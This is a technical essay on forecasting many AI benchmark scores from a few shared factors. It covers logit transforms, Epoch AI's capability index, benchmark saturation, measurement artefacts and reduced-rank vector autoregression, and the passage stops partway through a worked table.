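# Forecasting many AI benchmarks from a few shared factors: reduced-rank autoregression, dynamic principal components and benchmark-specific jumps

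## The benchmark panel and the forecasting problem

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A language model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions, SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, and FrontierMath has several hundred original and very hard math problems. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and outside groups run their own tests. Most well-known models therefore have scores on several benchmarks, but hardly any have scores on all of them.

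Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of results, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models they have in common. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of that agreement comes from differences in model age, since a 2019 model and a 2025 model will rank the same way on almost any test. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks covering a wide span of release dates correlate more strongly for this reason. Still, the pattern suggests a simpler way to forecast. If a few hidden capabilities drive dozens of scores, a forecaster could estimate those capabilities, project them forward and calculate the scores from them.

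Economists have long modeled output, employment and prices with a few shared factors. Two of their methods, reduced-rank vector autoregression and dynamic principal components, seem well suited to AI benchmarks. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reduced-rank autoregression fitted to AI benchmark series, so the case for using one rests on theory and on evidence that researchers gathered for other purposes.

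### Two ways to build the table

A benchmark panel is a table of scores on many benchmarks over time. An analyst can give it one row per model release or turn each benchmark into a frontier series, which records the best score any released model has reached by each date.

| Month | Release | Maths score | Coding score | Maths frontier | Coding frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Model A | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
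| March | Model B | 15% | not tested | 20% | 40% |
| June | Model C | 35% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
| August | Model D | not tested | 60% | 35% | 60% |

The release layout keeps every result, but its rows are irregularly spaced in time. A small, cheap model also often follows a large, expensive one, so scores fall as well as rise for reasons unrelated to progress. The frontier layout puts every benchmark on one calendar, as time-series methods require, but it drops every model that set no record, such as Model B, and hides missing results. For example, nobody tested Model D on maths, but the maths frontier still has a value for August, and it looks the same as a value from a month without progress.

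Epoch AI fits its single capability scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to a release panel of 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models. Before fitting, it rescales scores so that guessing earns zero. On a test with four answer options, where guessing earns 25%, a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. It also corrects for known errors in the tests. In the first version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, 40% of the problems had errors, so the highest attainable score is 60% and a raw 30% becomes 50%. Epoch AI then takes each model's best result across settings such as thinking effort, drops models with fewer than four scores, and leaves out everything released before 2023.

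### The logit scale

Percentage scores are awkward to forecast because they can't go below 0 or above 100. If a score has risen from 70% to 80% to 90%, a straight line puts it at 110% two steps later. Equal gains also remove different shares of the remaining errors. Moving from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of them, while moving from 90% to 95% removes half.

The usual remedy is the logit,

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

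the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.20, 95% has 2.94 and 99% has 4.60; low scores mirror high ones, so 10% has −2.20. Suppose a forecast adds 0.8 logits. Starting from 50%, that leads to 69%. Starting from 90%, it leads to 95.2%. However often the forecaster adds another 0.8, the score that comes out after converting back never reaches 100%.

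*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes BenchPress, a tool for filling in missing benchmark scores, and tries several transforms, including the logit. BenchPress clips scores slightly away from 0 and 1 (where the logit is infinite), transforms them, and standardises each benchmark to mean zero and variance one. After predicting, it undoes these steps in reverse order.

On a hard new benchmark, the choice of clipping threshold can determine the size of the first jump. FrontierMath's Tier 4 had 48 private problems in its first version, so a model that solves one of them scores 2.1%, or −3.85 logits. If the previous record was zero, clipping at 0.5% puts that record at −5.29 logits, and clipping at 0.1% puts it at −6.91. Solving one problem therefore raises the record by 1.4 logits with the first threshold and 3.1 with the second.

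### Autoregression, rank and factors

The simplest forecast of a series uses only its own past. A vector autoregression, or VAR, forecasts each series from the recent past of all of them. Let $x_t$ be the list of logit scores, or of their changes, in period $t$. With one period of memory the model is

$$x_t = c + A\,x_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where $c$ holds constants and $u_t$ is the surprise, the part of this period's values that last period's values did not predict. The table of weights $A$ is the coefficient matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight that last period's value on benchmark $j$ gets in the forecast for benchmark $i$, so 59 benchmarks call for 59 × 59 weights.

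The rank of $A$ is the number of independent combinations of past values that the forecasts use. For example, a model of three benchmarks in maths, coding and science might forecast every change from the average of last quarter's three changes. The forecast could be 1.2 times that average for maths, 0.9 times for coding and 0.5 times for science. The matrix would have nine entries but a rank of one, because all three forecasts come from a single number. If the gap between last quarter's maths and science changes also helped to predict, the rank would be two. In a reduced-rank VAR, the analyst forces the rank of $A$ to be small.

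Factor models start from the present rather than the past. A factor is an unobserved quantity that moves many benchmarks at once, and a loading is how strongly one benchmark responds to it:

$$x_{it} = \lambda_i f_t + e_{it}.$$

Here $f_t$ is the factor, $\lambda_i$ is the loading of benchmark $i$, and $e_{it}$ is the benchmark-specific part, which the factor does not explain. If the factor rises by 0.5 and a coding benchmark has a loading of 1.2, the shared part of its rise is 0.6 logits. If the score rose by 0.9, the other 0.3 is specific to that benchmark. *Factor Models and Structural Vector Autoregressions in Macroeconomics* (Stock and Watson, 2016) sets out a dynamic version for economists, in which there may be several factors and the factors follow a VAR. The VAR makes forecasting possible because it relates the factors to their past values. Without such a relationship, scores could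 share nearly all of their movement within a quarter, because the same new models arrive on every leaderboard, and still not help predict the next quarter.

### A short and ragged record

These methods were developed on very different data. *FRED-MD* (McCracken and Ng, 2015) describes a standard example, a database of 134 monthly series on the US economy that begins in 1959 and had 675 months of observations by 2015. Dropping four series leaves a table of 130 with no gaps from 1960 to 2014. The original oil price series stopped, and its replacement began only in 1986; 19 of the 134 series needed adjustments of this kind. But the data staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis do the splicing once for all users, and the spliced oil series still measures the price of oil.

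A benchmark series that starts in January 2023 has at most 48 monthly values by the end of 2026, and many series began much later. Companies choose when to release models, and METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model some time after release or skip it. A model needs only four scores to enter Epoch AI's panel, so 55 of the 59 cells in its row can be empty. Records are scarce even on popular tests. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) covers 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, using data up to November 2021. The average is fewer than four per benchmark, and no benchmark had more than 13.

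Benchmarks also wear out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level anyone has observed. (If the top models are indistinguishable for some other reason, perhaps because all of them are stuck at a low score, they speak of stagnation.) Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth model, $s_1 - s_5$, with the standard error of that gap:

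$$S = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right].$$

A saturation score near 1 means that the test no longer separates the leading models. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation. That share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those older than 60 months, a difference that was not statistically significant on its own. In a joint regression, age and test set size had the most consistent effects, and keeping the test questions private had no visible effect.

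The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index accounts for test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions rather than the number itself. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and its first and fifth models score 90% and 87%. Their formula gives an index of about 0.64. With the full 10,000, the index would be practically zero, because a three-point gap on so large a test is far outside sampling error. Changing how test size is counted mostly preserves the ranking of benchmarks (rank correlations are about 0.9), but fewer than a quarter of benchmarks stay in the same one of the study's five classes. So "about half" is a rough figure. Epoch AI staff estimate in the podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that most benchmarks now saturate within months and that very good ones may last a year or two.

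The pattern of missing scores makes forecasting harder. Developers have little reason to keep reporting a test that every leading model passes, and people who build new tests pick tasks that current models fail. Each column of the panel therefore covers only the period when its test was neither too hard nor too easy. An analyst can estimate how an old benchmark and a new one move together only from the few months when models still scored differently on both.

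### Why a frontier series is a staircase

A frontier series is a running maximum, so it can only stay where it is or step up. This shape appears even when nothing is improving. Imagine a hundred models released one after another, each score an independent draw from the same distribution. The $n$th model sets a record with probability $1/n$, and the expected number of records is

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{100} \approx 5.2,$$

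with fewer than one of them falling in the second half of the sequence. A chart of the frontier would have a few early steps and then long plateaus, and a reader could easily see breakthroughs and stagnation in what is pure luck.

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tracks records in nine domains, from superconductors to Formula 1, including 385 AI tasks and 10,439 algorithms. Records accumulated faster than the logarithmic rate that independent random draws produce, though more slowly than the number of attempts. They also clustered, in that the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the wait for the next one tended to be. Independent draws don't have this dependence on past waiting times. Clustered records in a benchmark series therefore need an explanation, while long plateaus are weak evidence of anything.

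Yin and Wang count attempts, but forecasters work in calendar time, for which the closest parallel comes from outside AI. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) built frontiers for electronic components such as memory chips, taking the running maximum of each year's 99th percentile. In three-year windows that began with a substantial advance, the first year supplied on average 79.3% of the total gain, partly because the windows were chosen to begin with an advance. Adding data on the surrounding products and manufacturers to models for 204 capabilities did not improve forecasts of the next advance over those based on the frontier's own history. Electronic components are very different from AI benchmarks, but this result suggests that adding plentiful related data may not improve forecasts.

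Noise makes the staircase worse. On the original Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% with a standard error of 6 points. If five equally able models each had a true score of 19% and independent errors of that size, the best of the five would on average score about 26%. The frontier would record 26%, and it would never come down again. (In practice the models face the same questions, so their errors overlap and the bias is smaller.)

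A linear forecast fits such a series badly from month to month. Suppose a frontier gains 0.6 logits once every six months, at an unpredictable time. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is a gain of 0.1 logits every month, which is too high in five months out of six and too low by 0.5 in the sixth, but about right over a year or more. How the analyst dates scores also matters. One strong release may lift ten frontiers, but if evaluators take between a day and four months to run the ten tests, the panel will contain ten separate jumps unless the analyst dates each score by the model's release. However, dating by release puts scores in the table before anyone knew them, so a backtest would give the forecaster information from the future.

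### Jumps that come from the measurement

Some steps in a score series have nothing to do with the model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence on AI progress up to 12 August 2026 and begins with an equation for a single score. With the subscripts on the score and the error left out, it reads

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\,p,r,j) + \varepsilon.$$

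The score $Y$ is for model $m$ on version $v$ of benchmark $b$, under a prompting or agent protocol $p$ and an inference budget $r$ (how much computation the model may spend on its answers), as marked by judge $j$ at date $t$. The capability $\theta$ may have several dimensions, $h$ turns it into a score, and $\varepsilon$ is error. Costa uses the equation to keep track of what affects a score and does not fit it to data. A chart of progress usually records only $m$, $b$ and $t$, so any change in the other four looks like a change in $\theta$.

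The audit covers 62 systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, including 62 model releases and 62 benchmark results. Costa wanted to relate capability to training compute, but only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR measurement. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR result. METR's programme also supplied 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative events, so errors in its task set or method would affect almost three-quarters of that evidence. Costa picked this sample by hand for a compute analysis, and a panel of ordinary benchmark scores would have a wider range of sources. The small overlap is harder to dismiss, since it shows that two reasonably full columns can share only a few rows.

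Costa also examined what happens when a new version of a test replaces an old one. For seven models with results on both versions of METR's measure, a doubling on the old scale corresponded to 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Joining the two series end to end would therefore make progress appear to speed up at the join. For six models with results on both the general-knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 1.31 in raw percentages but 0.98 in logits, so on the logit scale the new test looks like the old one shifted down by a constant. This is only weak evidence in favour of logits, because with six models the interval runs from 0.79 to 1.16. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of one would take 23 systems with results on both tests.

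METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an update that expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and changed the testing software. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not changed. METR attributes most of this to the changes in tasks and to random noise, and the new estimates mostly lie within the old confidence intervals, which were very wide. It re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, so a long series has to mix the two versions. Statistical modelling choices can also change the estimates for frontier models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling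 mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

FrontierMath has also changed repeatedly. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the token budget (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) in November 2025, after which Epoch AI reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. Two faulty problems were fixed in January 2026. In June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a new version addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

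Inference budgets need particular care in a panel because they affect some benchmarks much more than others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), all at or working with the UK's AI Security Institute, gave six models far more tokens than usual and let them resubmit answers. Moving from the usual budget to the larger one raised average scores by 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath and 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It added 0.3 points on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budget was already large, and 0.3 on the medical test HealthBench, where it was tiny. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on 12 problems. Even so, a general move to bigger budgets would raise scores in some columns of a panel and barely change others, which could easily look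 like a second capability in a factor analysis.

Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that supplies a model's prompts and tools. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds alone changes SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that the results Epoch AI collects from external sources generally do not use the same scaffold for every model. Several such differences can affect a single score. A contributor to the online discussion *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* complained that OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath where Epoch AI reported 11%. Epoch AI suggests that a stronger scaffold, more computation or a different subset of the problems could explain such gaps. In logits, the two figures differ by 1.3, about the same as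 the difference between 50% and 79%.

### What the other scores can add

Measurement changes can distort the panel by producing what looks like a shared factor or a benchmark-specific jump. When everyone adopts a better scaffold in the same spring, scores on many agent benchmarks rise together, whereas correcting an answer key changes scores on only one benchmark. Real jumps also occur on single benchmarks, and it can be impossible to distinguish them from corrections using the scores alone.

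In what Stock and Watson call the exact dynamic factor model, the parts of different series that the shared factors don't explain are unrelated to one another. Once a forecaster knows the factors and a series' own history, the other series add nothing. Other benchmarks therefore help only by improving estimates of the factors, which can't be observed directly. Someone who thinks one general capability drives nearly all scores will expect an index of that capability to be enough. Someone who thinks that, for example, mathematics and agentic coding follow partly separate paths will want a few factors, each with its own dynamics. If scores change largely because of causes specific to each benchmark, even perfect knowledge of the factors would leave most of a score's movement unexplained. These three positions differ on how much the other scores can tell a forecaster about next year's change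 in a score, beyond what its own past reveals.

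## The view that one general capability factor is enough

The simplest of the three views is that one general capability drives nearly all scores, so a forecaster has only one factor to project. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* develops this idea most fully, and the ECI grew out of it. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, acknowledge that one number can't capture everything a model can do. They used one because few people had tried to combine separate benchmarks into a single scale, and they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work.

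One general capability factor might explain much of the variation in benchmark scores, because developers improve models largely by training them with more computation and better methods, which tend to help on many kinds of task at once. In the paper's data, estimated capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

### One scale for models and tests

The method rests on one equation:

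$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI compares capability and difficulty to the Elo ratings of chess players and chess puzzles, which use the same scale.

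The slope controls how fast scores rise as models improve. If all the tasks on a benchmark are about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallow slope.

Test designers use nearly the same equation for individual exam questions, under the name item response theory. The Rosetta Stone paper applies it to whole-benchmark averages because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Using averages makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary, because splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would make its questions count about twice as much.

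The scores alone don't determine the scale or zero point of capability $C$ and difficulty $D$. For example, a slope of 2, a capability of 2.65 and a difficulty of 3.0 predict the same score as a slope of 1, a capability of 5.3 and a difficulty of 6.0. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty also leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers fixed the scale by setting the slope of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. Without some such choice, estimates from different fits would not be comparable.

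To fit the equation, a computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts all of them together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so any trend over time in the estimated capabilities comes from the scores.

### How much one number explains

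The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks and included 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or about a fifth. Fixing two parameters to set the scale leaves 253 free parameters, with about five scores for each.

The average $R^2$ (the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for) was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The paper's mean squared error for the S-curve corresponds to a typical miss of about 10 percentage points on a single score. However, these figures describe how well the equation fits existing scores. The models also date from early 2023 to late 2025, and differences in age raise the $R^2$ just as they raise the rank correlations between benchmarks.

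A comparison with METR's time horizons gives better evidence, because the horizons weren't part of the fit. The researchers related $C$ to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models that had both, and checked the result on the rest, reporting an $R^2$ of 0.85. GPQA Diamond scores alone gave 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. A few single benchmarks did better than $C$, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but each had at most 13 models in common with METR. So $C$ seems to contain information that most single benchmarks lack.

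The single-factor estimate of progress also holds up fairly well when the mix of benchmarks changes. The best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When the team dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times, the median was 0.54 and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of period mattered more, since adding the sparse results from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42.

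To look for signs that developers were training towards particular tests, the researchers also compared nine recent benchmarks that large developers had publicly reported with ten that they hadn't. Capability estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, equal to between two and three months of progress at the usual rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference was not statistically significant. This somewhat supports the one-factor view, though a comparison of only 19 benchmarks could easily miss a modest effect.

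### From one capability to a whole panel

Taking logits of both sides of the equation removes the curve:

$$\text{logit}\big(\text{score}(m,b)\big) = \alpha_b C_m - \alpha_b D_b.$$

On the logit scale, every benchmark score is a linear function of the same capability $C$. This is a one-factor model in which $C$ is the factor, the slope $\alpha_b$ is the loading, and $-\alpha_b D_b$ is a constant for each benchmark. If the frontier's capability rises by $\Delta C$, each benchmark's frontier series should rise by $\alpha_b\,\Delta C$ logits. A forecaster who knows the slopes and difficulties therefore only has to forecast $C$.

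GPT-5 had an estimated capability of 2.65. Adding a year of progress at the average rate gives 3.20, and a second year gives 3.75. The benchmarks in this table are invented to show what the equation implies.

| Benchmark | Slope | Difficulty | Score at C = 2.65 | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 2 | 2.0 | 79% | 92% | 97% |
| Science | 2 | 3.0 | 33% | 60% | 82% |
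| Coding | 4 | 3.3 | 7% | 40% | 86% |
| Research maths | 2 | 4.0 | 6% | 17% | 38% |

The science score rises from 33% to 60% because its logit goes from $2 \times (2.65 - 3.0) = -0.7$ to $2 \times (3.20 - 3.0) = 0.4$. General knowledge and research maths also gain 1.1 logits, but their scores rise by less than half as many percentage points. Coding gains 2.2 logits because its slope is twice as steep.

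If progress ran at the bottom or the top of the 95% interval, the science score after a year would be 55% or 65%. That range is 10 points wide, while a typical miss of 10 points in either direction on a single score spans 20. A forecaster who accepts this view should therefore expect less error over one year from the general trend than from individual benchmarks' deviations from their curves.

The view makes definite predictions about the order in which benchmarks fall. Frontier models should reach 50% on the easier test first. In Epoch AI's data, for example, GPT-5 mini at medium effort scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, an American school maths contest, when it scored only 19% on FrontierMath. The order of saturation can be different, because slopes matter too. A benchmark reaches 90% when

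$$C = D_b + \frac{\ln 9}{\alpha_b} \approx D_b + \frac{2.2}{\alpha_b}.$$

In the invented example, models reach 50% on the science test after about 8 months and on the coding test after about 14. But they reach 90% on the science test after 32 months and on the coding test after 26.

The one-factor view also predicts that surprises on single benchmarks won't last. Suppose the best science score after one year is 75% instead of the forecast 60%, while scores on other benchmarks match their forecasts. If one capability is enough, the extra 15 points are noise or a quirk of one model. They are useful only for the little information they give about $C$, so the forecast for the following year stays at about 82%. If the surprise instead reflects a lasting improvement in science, the same logit gap should carry over, and the forecast should be 90%.

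New benchmarks are harder to forecast because their slopes and difficulties are estimated from very few informative scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its difficulty estimates for the newest tests are probably somewhat too high. Most models still score near zero on these tests, where the S-curve is nearly flat. Suppose a test has a true slope of 2 and a difficulty of 3.0, and no model above a capability of 2.0 has taken it. The equation predicts 12% for a model at 2.0 and 5% for one at 1.5. A slope of 1.5 and a difficulty of 3.33 would predict 12% and 6%, a difference that would be hard to detect on a test with a few hundred questions. Yet if capability grows by 0.55 units a year, the second set of values puts a 90% score about 15 months later. If the difficulty estimates are too high, as suspected, forecasts for new tests will tend to predict high scores too late.

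### The current index

Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian method for fitting the same equation. The method starts with broad assumptions about every capability, difficulty and slope, then uses the scores to narrow each to a range of plausible values. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a main reason for the change. Epoch AI also now sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

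Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two real benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the new scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, faster than before. At that rate, the frontier would take two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and less than a year on ARC-AGI.

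The new fit also treats noise more carefully. It lets each benchmark have its own noise level $\sigma_b$, and the expected spread of scores around a prediction $\mu$ is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

With $\sigma_b = 0.1$, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at a predicted score of 50% and 4.4 points at 95%. High scores are still less informative about capability, because the curve is much flatter there. On a benchmark as shallow as WeirdML, the noise is equivalent to about 5 ECI points at 50% and 11 at 95%. Epoch AI now admits a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, but it keeps all the scores of a model that qualifies.

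Perfect scores cause a separate problem because the beta distribution Epoch AI uses can't produce exactly 0 or 1. Epoch AI therefore clips scores to between 0.1% and 99.9%, and the choice of limit affects the fit much as it affects logits. Tim H (2026) raised this issue in November in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. It matters more as models get perfect scores on more tests.

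Even so, the general trend has been quite steady on the new scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 0.84 units apart in the original paper and are 20 points apart now, so one old unit is worth about 24 points. Extrapolating the paper's 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points, from GPT-5's release in August 2025 would have predicted a frontier of about 163 a year later. In the summer of 2026 the record was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June. The match is partly luck, since the 90% interval for that model runs from 159 to 166.

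A model's index value can also change after its release. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a leading score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. By 23 October, Fable 5.1 had 166, level with Gemini 4 Argon and just behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI notes that values can shift slightly with each refit, even for models with no new results. A forecast of "an ECI of 180" is therefore harder to check later than a forecast of actual benchmark scores.

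### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A serious objection is that scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much, so the spacing of the scale comes from the equation rather than the models.

The spacing of the capability scale comes mostly from the S-curve, which treats a move from 60% to 80% as equal to a move from 80% to 91%. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% would equate it with a move from 80% to 100%. The Rosetta Stone team tried such a line, and it fitted the data about as well as the S-curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.868 against 0.864. So the scores give little reason to prefer one spacing over the other.

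Both versions assume that all benchmarks share one curve, which the fit can only shift or stretch. It isn't obvious why tests of geography, programming and story writing should all have the same shape. Without this assumption, the spacing between capability values is arbitrary. If we define a new capability scale $K = e^{C}$ and replace each benchmark's curve with $\sigma(\alpha_b(\ln K - D_b))$, every predicted score stays the same. But the frontier that moved in equal steps from 2.65 to 3.20 to 3.75 now moves from 14 to 25 to 43, so steady progress becomes accelerating progress. We couldn't tell from any collection of scores which scale is the true one.

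The choice of benchmarks can also make steady progress look like a speed-up, if new benchmarks separate models more sharply than old ones did. The slopes are meant to correct for this, but they do so properly only if the shared curve is right. Agreement with METR's time horizons doesn't settle whether it is, because METR also estimates them with an S-curve, fitted to the logarithm of task length. The same progress also looks very different on the two measures. By the paper's conversion, an ordinary year's gain of 0.55 units on the capability scale multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6.

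A defender of the one-factor view can accept most of this. A forecaster needs correct scores, so scales that give the same scores are equally good. The order in which models reach 50% on different benchmarks doesn't depend on the spacing. The spacing does matter when someone extends a straight line into the future, but the resulting forecasts can be checked, and the better scale for this purpose is the one that forecasts more accurately. For example, a straight line through the first two values of $K$, 14 and 25, reaches 35 in the second year, which gives a science score of 75%, compared with 82% from a straight line in $C$.

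This reply works well for forecasts of scores a year or two ahead. It is much less convincing as a defense of claims that AI progress has doubled in speed, or that one release was twice as big an advance as another. Those claims assume that distances on the capability scale are meaningful, and a good record of forecasting scores wouldn't show that they are.

### Where models depart from the curve

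The one-factor equation also implies that, whatever the spacing, the most capable model should have the highest expected score on every benchmark, because every curve rises with $C$. Noise would occasionally put another model ahead, but those exceptions should follow no pattern.

In practice, the prediction errors do follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the fitted equation predicted scores that were too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, where models work out where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats this as weak evidence that Anthropic put more effort into code and Google DeepMind into images. The paper also mentions an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component with a similar pattern.

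The pattern has continued among newer models. Epoch AI now calculates separate index values for maths and software engineering, on the same scale as the general one. A model with a maths value of 170 has the maths scores expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra, with a general ECI of 166, had 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had a general ECI of 164 but 167 in software engineering. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, GPT-6 Astra's four extra points in maths add 0.84 logits, enough to raise an expected score from 50% to 70%.

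These gaps matter much more for predicting how one company's next model will do on one test than for predicting a frontier series, which may keep rising smoothly even while different companies lead in coding and maths. They would also affect frontier series if the whole industry focused on, say, coding, because coding scores would then rise above the level expected from general capability.

The index is also a limited guide to tasks outside the panel. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two named in the title, which had the highest ECI values. One factor could still describe benchmarks well, but a forecaster couldn't treat a high value as a direct measure of usefulness at work.

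For individual benchmarks, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is more cautious than the full one-factor view. It suggests that the general trend could help forecast benchmarks with few results, but only after checking that the benchmark doesn't depend heavily on a more specific skill. If it does, the researchers think that extrapolating from the benchmark's own past scores may work better.

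## The view that a few factors suffice: reduced-rank vector autoregression

The one-factor equation's errors follow a pattern, with some developers' models stronger on code and others on images. A forecaster who expects these differences to last, but still thinks scores move together, can use two or three factors instead of one. Forecast progress in maths and agentic coding could then speed up at different times, while dozens of benchmark forecasts would still depend on only a few numbers.

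A reduced-rank VAR is one way to build such a forecast. Unlike the ECI, which doesn't use dates, it uses combinations of this quarter's scores that predict next quarter's. The model leaves out any combination that doesn't help to predict the next quarter, even if it accounts for most of the current variation.

### From past scores to forecasts

Let $y_t$ list $N$ frontier series in quarter $t$, in logits, after the analyst has subtracted each series' trend. A value of 0.8 means that a record is 0.8 logits above its trend. With one quarter of memory, the model is

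$$y_t = AB'\,y_{t-1} + e_t,$$

where $A$ and $B$ each have $N$ rows and $r$ columns, $B'$ is $B$ with its rows and columns swapped, and $e_t$ is the error. The forecaster first calculates $f_{t-1} = B'y_{t-1}$, which gives $r$ weighted sums of last quarter's values. These sums are the factors. (In this model they are combinations of observed scores, so the forecaster can calculate them directly.) The loadings in $A$ then spread the factors over all the series. Barratt, Dong and Boyd (2020), in *Low Rank Forecasting*, describe these two steps as encoding the past and decoding it into a forecast. The few numbers in between summarise everything about the past that the forecast uses.

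Take three benchmarks, in maths, coding and science, and a single factor with

$$A = (0.9,\ 0.6,\ 0.3), \qquad B = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0).$$

Suppose maths is now 0.8 logits above its trend, coding is 0.4 above and science is 0.2 below. The factor is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0 \times (-0.2) = 0.6,$$

and multiplying it by the loadings gives forecasts of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.18. If the trend for each benchmark were at 60% next quarter, the forecast scores would be 72%, 68% and 64%.

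To forecast a second quarter, the analyst feeds the first forecasts back into the model. The factor becomes $0.5 \times 0.54 + 0.5 \times 0.36 = 0.45$, which is 0.75 times its previous value. The same multiplier, $B'A = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.3 = 0.75$, applies at every further step.

| Quarter | Factor | Maths | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last observed | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.400 | −0.200 |
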